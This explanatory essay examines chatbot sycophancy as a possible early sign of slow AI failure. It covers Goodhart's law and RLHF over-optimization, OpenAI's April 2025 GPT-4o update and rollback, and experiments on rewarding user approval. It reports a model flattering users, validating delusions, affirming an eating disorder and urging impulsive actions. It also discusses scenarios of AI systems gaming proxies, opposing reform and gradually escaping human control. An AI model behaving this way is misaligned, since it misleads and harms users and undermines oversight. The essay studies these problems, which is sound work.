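# Chatbot sycophancy and user harm as possible early signs of slow AI failure

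## The slow-failure story and two readings of the chatbot episodes

Chatbot sycophancy is the tendency of a conversational AI model to agree with, flatter or validate its user, even when doing so is inaccurate or against the user's interests. It became a public issue in 2025. In April, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released an update to its model GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Reports also spread of delusional spirals and emotional dependence. In a delusional spiral, a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together over a long exchange; the term describes a pattern and is not a diagnosis. In emotional dependence, a person relies on a chatbot for comfort or company and finds the reliance hard to reduce, or lets it displace other relationships. Some years earlier, researchers had predicted that AI might fail society slowly. Systems would get better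 at whatever is easy to measure until that no longer matched what people want, and by then people would have lost the means to change course. The chatbot episodes may be small, early instances of that failure, or they may be tuning errors that companies quickly correct.

### Proxies and reward signals

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that people want but cannot easily measure, as test scores are for education. For a chatbot, the usual proxies are user ratings and engagement metrics, which measure how much people use a product, such as the share who return each day. Proxy optimization means improving a system's score on a proxy, and it can continue after higher scores stop reflecting what people wanted.

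Proxies tend to work tolerably well until someone optimizes for them. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of artificial agents, follows the researchers Manheim and Garrabrant in distinguishing four mechanisms that can produce the collapse. In the simplest, the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. A basketball team that recruits on height alone, for example, will get tall players, some of whom play badly. In the second, the correlation holds across the ordinary range but fails outside it, as when some warmth improves an answer but unlimited warmth ruins it. In the third,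 the proxy and the goal share a cause, but neither produces the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may go along with quality because informative answers run long, although padding an answer adds nothing. In the fourth, an agent games the measure on purpose. Failures outside the ordinary range may give little warning, because behaviour changes sharply as the optimization gets stronger.

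The damage from pushing a measure too far also varies. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, especially how often the gap is extreme.

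Goodhart's law is relevant to chatbots because of how developers train them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method. Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text, and train it on questions with good answers until it responds like an assistant. Next they ask people to compare answers to the same prompt, and train a separate model, the reward model, to predict those preferences as a single number. Then the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is the reward signal, and the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In practice, companies combine several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users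 like the answers among the things the company considers, and explains that the signals' relative weights shape the model's behavior.

The reward model's score is only a proxy for the quality of the chatbot's answers. Lambert explains that the score can keep rising through training while the actual quality rises, peaks and then falls, a pattern known as over-optimization. This differs from the more familiar problem of a model memorizing its training examples, because the chatbot does get better at what the score measures. In one experiment that he reproduces, researchers split a set of human preferences in half and built a reward model from each half, one to train the chatbot against and one to check the results. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model's score no longer came with gains on the second's.

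The usual defence is a penalty for straying too far from the model that training started with. In simplified form, training maximizes

r = r_θ − λ · D_KL(π_RL ‖ π_ref)

Here r_θ is the reward model's score, D_KL measures how far the trained chatbot's probabilities for its answers (π_RL) have moved from those of the original model (π_ref), and λ sets how heavily that movement counts. A large λ keeps the chatbot close to the original model but lowers its reward somewhat. Developers can therefore influence the outcome by setting λ and by choosing the data and the mix of signals. Even so, Lambert calls over-optimization "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF, because the reward comes from a learned model of people's preferences. He adds that preference data can reinforce sycophancy when it gives too much weight to sounding supportive or confident and too little to accuracy.

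### Christiano's prediction

The best-known version of the slow-failure story comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. He wrote *What failure looks like* (2019) to replace the picture of a malicious machine that seizes power overnight. Part I of the essay is titled "You get what you measure".

The slow-failure story begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many methods of persuasion and keep whichever ones work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the society he wants cannot work this way, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Christiano lists further pairs: making a person feel less uncertain versus increasing their knowledge, improving reported life satisfaction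 versus helping someone live a good life, and reducing reported crime versus preventing crime. The measurable goal in each pair is already easier to pursue. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search through enormous numbers of possible actions and keep those that score well, and it reinforces institutions' existing habit of favouring what they can count.

People then build proxies for what they care about and set AI systems to work on them. Christiano follows this through four cases:

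- Corporations deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, and profit eventually comes mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.
- Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the proceeds to affect the world, but advisors manipulate them into believing that they have had an effect.
- Law enforcement drives complaints down and the reported sense of security up, at first by providing security and later by hiding failures and suppressing complaints.
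- Legislation looks as though it addresses real problems, and comes to do so by undermining people's ability to perceive the problems at all.

Christiano writes that "for a while" people will overcome such problems by recognizing them, improving the proxies and adding ad hoc restrictions against manipulation and abuse. A company that notices its chatbot is flattering users and withdraws it within the week is therefore doing what Christiano predicts for the early period. A quick fix does not refute his story, but it does not confirm it either, since anyone who thinks the episode was a plain mistake would also expect one.

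People lose control later, and gradually. As the overall system grows more complex, fixing the proxies becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people leave that to trial and error as well, which again pursues something measurable. Eventually the systems' combined optimization works against large attempts at repair. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really do get richer for a time, informed observers disagree about whether the situation is bad, and a country that slows down sharply falls behind the others.

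In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano compared the result to being a very rich person whose instructions to subordinates never produce results, and who cannot work out whom to hold responsible. He said people could not simply take the work back from the AI systems because they would have nothing comparably efficient to hand it to, and because they might be unsure whether things were going badly until the systems could stop them.

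Part II of the essay describes a different danger, AI systems that seek influence for its own sake and may cause a sudden breakdown. Christiano also suggests there that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never get a medium-sized warning.

### Why people might not be able to turn back

The essay is vague about why correction should stop working. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) identifies five mechanisms that could produce lock-in, a state in which people can no longer reverse a harmful arrangement even if they see the harm.

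The first mechanism is short-term incentives. Companies and governments that decline to use an effective but badly aimed system lose ground to those that use it, so each has reason to keep using it even when all would be better off stopping. Clarke's example is the use of biased predictive algorithms by American police departments. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted this example in a comment on the essay, because it is not obvious that people who thought it over would prefer higher crime, higher costs and human bias to the algorithms. The second mechanism is regulatory capture, in which those who profit from a system lobby against limits on it, as Facebook did when it spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019. The third is genuine ambiguity. The figures the systems optimize will look excellent, while critics may have only a vague sense that life is worse than it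 could be.

Clarke argues that these three delay a remedy and that the remaining two could make the delay permanent. Dependency sets in when a society can no longer run without the systems and has stopped teaching people the skills to replace them. He compares giving them up to giving up electricity. Opposition comes from the systems themselves and need not involve a grand plan. For example, an automated police service that minimizes complaints might offer better protection to people who do not file any. More general systems could divide the public or undermine the leaders of a reform movement. Shah, too, put the most weight on dependency and opposition.

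Clarke thinks the closest precedent is the colonization of New Zealand. Each Māori tribe gained at first from trading land for guns, but once the British had established themselves, they turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. Clarke calls reasoning from such precedents far from decisive. He also points out that the story assumes AI systems are already responsible for a very large part of the economy. No chatbot held such a position in 2025, so the episodes could at most belong to the opening stage of a slow failure.

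*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to function. AI that replaces the labour and thought removes that second, mostly unnoticed support. The damage also spreads from one system to another, since a company that gains economic power can use it to shape law and opinion. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, and even if each one does exactly what its instructions specify. On chatbots, the paper argues that AI companions supply affection and patience that people find scarce, and that AI could find psychological weak points more efficiently than recommendation algorithms and A/B tests (which compare how users behave when given different versions of a product) already do. *Why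 do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted technological progress.

### The precursor reading and the tuning-error reading

On the precursor reading, the chatbot episodes match the slow-failure story in detail, on a small scale. Christiano's first contrast is between persuading people and helping them find out what is true. A thumbs-up button is a much better measure of persuasion than of truth, because a user who feels reassured and clever may well press it regardless of the answer's quality. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. When it released the April update, it also followed good test figures over a signal that was harder to measure, the feeling among some of its expert testers that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

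Little in that sequence is specific to one model. Companies that compete for users will collect data on approval and use, which is easy to gather in bulk, and optimizing hard enough for approval will produce flattery. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, drew a similar lesson from the company's explanation. In a remark reproduced in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a post that collects reactions to the explanation, he said that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. If this is right, a rollback removes one instance of the problem but leaves the pressure toward flattery in place. The better tests that follow are the improved proxies that Christiano expects in the early period.

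On the tuning-error reading, the causes look ordinary and fixable. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had seemed beneficial, combined to weaken the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Developers can correct that fault by changing how the signals are weighted. The company restored the earlier version and promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch.

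Developers have made such repairs before. In 2023 some chatbots refused harmless requests because of single alarming words. In an exchange that Lambert reproduces, a model declines to explain how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program, because harming a living being would be unethical. Many people blamed "too much RLHF". Developers changed the training data and narrowed the set of topics that called for refusal, and the behaviour became less common. Since the same method led to excessive refusals in 2023 and flattery two years later, developers seem to be still learning to control it. Bad proxies are not new either. Clarke himself gives the example of the pressure on academics to publish, which does some harm but is plausibly still worth having. Someone who holds this reading can accept that chatbots did users serious harm while maintaining that the harm had separate, local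 causes which ordinary correction removes.

One weakness of this precedent is that refusals annoyed customers, so reducing them served both the companies' commercial interest and the users' welfare. Flattery pleases at least some of the people it harms, and a company may find that removing it reduces approval or use. The two readings differ mainly over whether the cause remains after the fix. Both are compatible with a particular release having been a mistake in which a proxy played some role.

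The slow-failure story also risks becoming unfalsifiable, because its defenders could count every quick fix as the expected early correction and every slow one as the beginning of lock-in. Any test of the story has to examine what kind of correction took place, as well as whether there was one.

### Six questions to put to each case

1. Was a proxy optimized, and did harm rise with it? If the episodes are precursors, it should be possible to name the score, to show that training or product decisions pushed it up, and to find more harm where the push was stronger, which is the strong form of Goodhart's law. A tuning error leaves a more irregular trace, such as one badly weighted signal or an untested combination of changes, and the same proxy does no damage at a more modest weight. Some harm may have no proxy behind it at all. A chatbot might fail in very long conversations simply because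 nobody had tested those, and such a case would count against the precursor reading.

2. Did the proxy's own readings hide the harm? Clarke describes CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and that came to influence officers' pay and promotion. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the fall was only about 40%. The precursor reading expects something similar from chatbots: satisfaction and use look healthy while users come to harm, because the satisfaction is part of what is going wrong. On the tuning-error reading the blind spot is just a missing test, and once developers add it the problem shows up in the figures.

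3. What revealed it? A company's routine monitoring may catch a problem early, which is how correction of a tuning error ought to go. Or the news may come late and from outside, through users, journalists, doctors or lawsuits, while the company's own figures still look good. That would fit the precursor reading better. The evidence here is weaker than it seems, since Christiano expects people to recognize failures in the early period by one route or another.

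4. Did the correction change the objective or only its visible results? Developers can stop rewarding approval, or reward it less. They can also leave training as it was and add an instruction, a filter or a warning notice. Changes to the objective are what the tuning-error reading predicts, and patches are what the precursor reading predicts. New tests are harder to classify, because a score for sycophancy is itself a proxy that later training may optimize. The thing to look for is whether behaviour also improves in conversations that the test does not resemble.

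5. Who had reason to resist the correction? Clarke's incentives, lobbying and dependency would appear here in miniature: a company whose growth depends on use, rivals ready to take its customers, users attached to the very behaviour that harms them. If the tuning-error reading is right, resistance should be slight, because bad publicity and unhappy customers give the company the same reason to act as everyone else. Motive and conduct need separating. A company that had a good deal to lose and corrected the fault promptly anyway is better evidence for the tuning-error reading than one that had nothing to lose.

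6. Does correction get harder as systems become more capable? A single episode cannot answer this; it takes a comparison of successive models. If the faults are tuning errors, sycophancy should decline as developers gain tests and experience. If they are precursors, it should survive repeated fixes, or become subtler and move to places where nobody is measuring. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a reason for caution about early successes. The models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their proxy deliberately, and the regularities that it found may break down once models can. Easy corrections to present chatbots would therefore be good evidence about present chatbots and rather poor evidence about much stronger ones.

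## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and its rollback

OpenAI made GPT-4o the default model in ChatGPT in May 2024 and kept changing it under the same name. Over the next year, it released five major updates that dealt mainly with the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI began to withdraw the update of 25 April 2025 after three days.

OpenAI explained the failure in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and in a more detailed account on 2 May. Seven months later, the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported much that the company had left out. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

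### How OpenAI built the update

For an update of this kind, OpenAI tests many small changes separately, combines them into a single model and then evaluates that model for release. The April changes included new ways of using user feedback, improvements to memory and more recent training data. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers produced many versions of GPT-4o from slightly different recipes and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Employees called one of these HH.

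Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this data is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI believes the update weakened its primary reward signal, but it did not explain what that signal measured or how much weight each signal carried.

OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on users' preferences well before April. Sam Schechner and colleagues describe the method, which employees called LUPO ("local user preference optimization"), in a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. People who worked on the model told the Journal that early versions trained heavily this way were hardly better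 at science or reasoning in internal tests. The same versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two models' answers. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

It is less clear whether using thumbs data was new. On 29 April OpenAI described such feedback as a standard part of how it teaches its models, but three days later it called the thumbs signal an addition that came with this update. In remarks reproduced in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe took this to mean that the company had never before used thumbs data as a reward. The second post's description of the signal as new also surprised the programmer Simon Willison, because OpenAI had been collecting the data for a couple of years. Both statements would be true if OpenAI had earlier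 used the ratings in some other way, such as to choose training examples, and first turned them into a direct reward in April, but neither post settles whether it did.

Memory may also have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 25 April mention a change to when the model saves memories. ChatGPT can store facts about a user and draw on earlier conversations, which can give it information about what that user likes to hear. For this reason, Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who wrote *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, predicted that memory would make flattery more effective. OpenAI had seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

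### An invented example of reward weights

A small calculation shows how an extra reward signal can change a model's behaviour even if the old signal stays in place. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan and that the model has two possible answers. The candid answer points out the flaws, and scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on user approval. The flattering answer scores 0.6 on the primary reward and 0.9 on approval. If training gives approval a weight of w and the primary reward the remaining 1 − w, the totals are:

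Candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

Flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer wins once 0.6 + 0.3w is greater than 0.8 − 0.4w. That happens when w exceeds 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

| Weight on approval (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | Candid |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.72 | Flattering |

In this example, the candid answer still scores higher on the primary reward by the same margin as before, but that reward now has too little weight to give it the higher total score. This happens without anyone deciding to reward flattery.

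The same arithmetic shows how changes can look harmless one at a time. Suppose the primary reward has four points of weight, and two teams each propose a new one-point signal that rewards approval. Either signal alone makes up a fifth of the total weight, so w is 0.2 and the candid answer scores higher. Together they make up a third, and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.67. Testing each signal separately would have missed the problem.

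Real training covers many prompts, and the tipping point differs between them, so flattery would spread gradually as w rises. Two of the changes that OpenAI named, memory and fresher data, are not reward signals, so any part they played in the failure would need a different explanation.

### What each check missed

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it. One was offline evaluations, which ran the model on fixed sets of questions covering areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The results were generally good, but OpenAI had no release test designed to measure sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. The company was also researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the release process. A sycophancy test was feasible, since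 Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a rival developer, had built one in 2022.

The safety evaluations could block a release, but they focused mostly on malicious users seeking harmful help from the model. A flattering model puts users at risk even when they have done nothing wrong. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It measured some other misbehaviour, such as deception, but used the results more to track progress than to stop launches. It reserved red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, for its most advanced models and risky new products, so a personality update would not automatically go through it.

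The A/B test recorded how a small number of users rated answers with a thumbs up or down, which answer they chose from a pair, and how they used the chatbot. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it measured much the same thing that training had rewarded. If people give flattering answers high ratings, a model that learns from those ratings will flatter them, and a test that collects their ratings will then record an improvement. New ratings can show that a model has learned the quirks of one batch of data, as in the experiment with two reward models that Lambert describes, but they can't reveal a bias that most raters share.

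The fourth check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", came closest to catching the problem. Experienced staff talk to the new model at length and judge whether it seems helpful, respectful and in keeping with the Model Spec. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the check and said that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going, and it validated users in over-the-top language.

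OpenAI and the employees who spoke to the Times differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some were more concerned about tone and style, and some felt the behaviour was slightly off. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. These accounts may both be accurate, because staff could have discussed the problem on Slack without recording it as a formal test result, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. But the warning was probably more specific than OpenAI's description suggests.

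### The decision to release

OpenAI therefore had good test scores and approval from users. Experts had objected, but no figure supported their objection. OpenAI says it released the model because of the positive signals from users who had tried it, a decision it has since called "the wrong call". It does not mention return visits in its explanation, although it lists usage patterns among the things its A/B tests measure. The claim that daily return counted in HH's favour comes from the employees who spoke to the Times.

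That claim fits what is known about the company's priorities. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT and oversaw the April update, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues had questioned why usage mattered. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. A spokesperson defended it by saying that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful to them. HH does not fit this defence well, because more people returned to a version that OpenAI soon judged unfit for use.

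### Release and rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that the company released the update only in ChatGPT and shared no new benchmark results, because the improvements were hard to quantify. The release notes described the changes to the model's manner as subtle. The Decoder's report on the rollout noted that Altman had already admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, and promised a fix.

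Users quickly began posting examples. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. Another claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley by sacrificing three cows and two cats, and ChatGPT replied that this was not wrong because the user had prioritized what mattered most. Fortune described a screenshot in which the model enthusiastically encouraged someone who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, includes a more worrying exchange in which ChatGPT provided affirmations celebrating hunger to a person pretending to have an eating disorder, who had asked for them. OpenAI agreed that the problem went beyond compliments and said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

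Screenshots of the model's sycophantic answers are poor evidence of how often it gave them, because users on X and Reddit had started baiting it into ridiculous answers, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report in To Vima. OpenAI didn't say what share of conversations was affected. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, even a small share would have meant a large number of conversations.

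OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer places before each conversation. Changing the system prompt works quickly because it needs no retraining, but it leaves the underlying model unchanged. On Monday 28 April the company began restoring an earlier version, and took about 24 hours to do so to avoid disrupting the service.

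At least two things could explain why the public reacted so differently from the A/B testers, who had liked HH. First, a person comparing two answers may enjoy a single compliment, but the pattern becomes noticeable after a weekend of them. OpenAI gave a similar explanation on 29 April, writing that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop. Second, most users may have gone on liking HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write only that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated it, and the company published no satisfaction figures for those days.

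### Which version came back

OpenAI told users that they now had an earlier version with more balanced behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was a late-March update, which employees called GG, and that it was also sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding, so GG again became the default for ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

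*The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies the version OpenAI restored as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, from the previous November, but the evidence favours the March version. OpenAI lists GPT-4o updates on 29 January and 27 March 2025, and on 29 April it wrote that it had reverted "the most recent update", which would take users back to the version of 27 March. The Journal's reporters, in the article that To Vima carried, also wrote that OpenAI returned to a March version and that the model remained sycophantic. The November date may come from confusion with the versions offered to outside developers. When OpenAI announced the March update, it had not yet given developers a dated version of it, so an older dated version could have looked like the latest one before April.

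It is harder to establish how sycophantic GG was. It was announced on 27 March as more intuitive and collaborative, with slightly more concise answers and fewer emojis. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, noted that it had just taken second place on LM Arena, which shows that people liked its answers but not why. The best support for the Times is Altman's statement, after the release of HH, that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, since HH was only one update. No published test compares GG with HH, so GG may have been much milder.

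Within days of the second post, Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) what tests for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run them, and whether the rollback had solved the problem. If the Times is right about GG, the rollback removed the worst of the sycophancy but left some in place.

### How well the cause is known

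OpenAI states without qualification that the update included a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that no release test tracked sycophancy, that the evaluations and the A/B test looked good, and that the company launched the update despite its testers' doubts. These points can count as established, because OpenAI is in a position to know them and most are embarrassing to admit.

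The explanation of why the model became sycophantic is more tentative. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part" once combined with the others, and it thought user feedback had likely amplified the shift. The Times later reported a more definite diagnosis from inside the company, where teams that examined the ingredients of HH found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That agrees with OpenAI's first impression, but the company has published neither the weightings nor the analysis. The direct way to check would be to retrain HH several times, leaving out a different ingredient each time, and measure how much each version flatters. Neither post reports such a comparison, though controlled evidence from other models shows that rewarding approval can produce flattery.

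GG makes a single cause less likely. If the thumbs reward was introduced with HH, it cannot explain why the March version was already sycophantic. The side-by-side comparisons that OpenAI had been using in training are an obvious candidate, since they also reward whatever users prefer. The thumbs reward would then have strengthened an existing tendency, which would fit OpenAI's word "amplifying".

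OpenAI's emphasis on short-term feedback is also open to doubt. On 29 April, it announced that it would address the problem by giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. But if the Times's sources are right, users were also more likely to return to HH daily, and a decision to come back the next day reflects more than a reaction to one answer. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would help only if the period were long enough for users to tire of flattery or discover that it had misled them.

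### Mowshowitz's criticism of the release process

In *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Mowshowitz called the first explanation "paper thin" and thanked OpenAI for the second, but he thought the company had learned too narrow a lesson. OpenAI had promised a test for sycophancy, but Mowshowitz objected that the company tests only for particular faults, so the next fault without a test could get through the same way. He wanted tests for everything in the Model Spec and a deliberate effort to think of other failures that might happen soon. Adler had made a similar point to Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback, saying it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from those it wanted.

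Mowshowitz was harsher about the decision to launch. He argued that when expert testers feel something is off, the company must at least find out why before releasing the model, and he would have given the testers a collective veto. OpenAI went some way towards this on 2 May, when it promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch and to block releases on qualitative grounds even when the A/B results look good. Mowshowitz accepted this as a form of veto, and was stunned that such concerns could not previously block a launch.

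The April episode supports him, because the testers were right and the figures were misleading, but it is only one episode. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025) grants that human experts may notice subtle shifts that benchmarks miss, but questions whether their judgements are stable or a good guide to how risky an update is. People's sense of what is appropriate varies, and it changes as they learn what the models can do. OpenAI has not said how often its testers disliked an update that turned out to be harmless, so outsiders cannot estimate how many good releases a veto would stop. Mowshowitz's more modest demand, that the company find the reason for the unease before launching, would be less disruptive. It might well have been enough in April, since the Model Behavior team could already describe what was wrong.

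OpenAI also promised fuller announcements that list known limitations, and an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some updates early. Mowshowitz welcomed the announcements but warned that an alpha phase is in effect a release, and said a model should be fit for everyone before volunteers get it.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether OpenAI should use thumbs ratings as a reward at all. Mowshowitz looked for a promise to stop doing this and use the ratings only to assess models, but found none. He reproduces a comment with a similar view from Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023. Shear argued that a model that learns to cheat on mathematics problems does little damage, while one that learns from user metrics will try to "hack our minds". OpenAI's reply, in effect, is that ratings also reveal real mistakes and that it can balance them against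 other signals. In the invented example, OpenAI would keep w below the tipping point, while Mowshowitz would set it to zero. OpenAI's approach requires knowing roughly where the tipping point is, which the company did not know in April.

Even with w set to zero, user approval would still have influenced which model was released. HH was one of several finished candidates, and it stood out because users in the A/B test preferred it. A company that trains without ratings and then releases whichever version users like best is still selecting for approval, although choosing among a handful of models selects for it far less strongly than training on millions of ratings does. Mowshowitz warned that A/B tests push towards sycophancy just as thumbs ratings do.

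## Experiments on rewarding user approval

OpenAI has not isolated the effect of the thumbs-up reward on GPT-4o, but researchers have studied the effects of rewarding user approval in other models. In those studies, they could control the training or compare people's ratings with another standard, such as whether an answer was true or whether advice would harm the person who took it. If people in these studies also rated answers highly when they were false or harmful, the April failure looks less like a problem specific to how one model was trained.

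### Human preference for agreement

The early experiments used models that are now far out of date, so they are partly of historical interest. Commercial assistants gave in to users very easily in 2023. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five of them, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, factual questions and challenged each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3, an Anthropic model, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%.

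Developers had trained all five assistants partly on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in this kind of feedback. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the answer they preferred. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers estimated how much each feature raised the chance that a person had preferred an answer. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

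A reward model trained on such choices can learn the same preference. The researchers took the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2 and tested it on 266 misconceptions, each paired with a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and a truthful one that did not. It scored the agreeable answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if it also explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a hard test, because the researchers had picked each agreeable answer as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts.

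People did somewhat better than those figures might suggest. Crowdworkers generally preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. But unlike many chatbot users, they did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves.

Stronger optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. One test used best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, so a larger n means stronger optimization. Two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured declined as n grew. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user and to repeat the user's mistakes, though it was already somewhat sycophantic when that training began. The researchers also made a less sycophantic reward model by placing a request for truthful answers before each conversation it scored. This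 slightly supports the tuning-error reading, because the developer could have had a better reward signal with almost no extra effort.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 openly available versions of models from five families, saved at different stages of training. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, seldom dropped a stated answer when the user objected. Every version with later training did so to some degree. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The result suggests that training after the base model contributes to this behaviour, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding approval, because later training also includes imitating example answers.

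### How true quality rises and falls

Measuring precisely when over-optimization sets in requires knowing the true quality of the answers at every stage of optimization, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges and defined its score, which they called the gold reward, as the true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of them, and optimized language models against those reward models.

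For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed this curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL distance, which measures how far a chatbot has moved from the original model and also appears in the usual training penalty. The original model has a reward of zero. α determines the early gains, and β the losses that build up as training goes on. For best-of-n sampling the curve is slightly different, R(d) = d(α − βd), but it also rises to a peak and then falls.

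The curve peaks where its slope, α − β log d − β, is zero. This happens at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the reward equals βd. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.48, which corresponds to a KL distance of about 20. The reward there is 0.4 × 4.48, or about 1.79.

| KL distance | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 1.79 |
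| 40 | 6.32 | 1.66 |
| 80 | 8.94 | 1.11 |
| 148 | 12.2 | about 0 |

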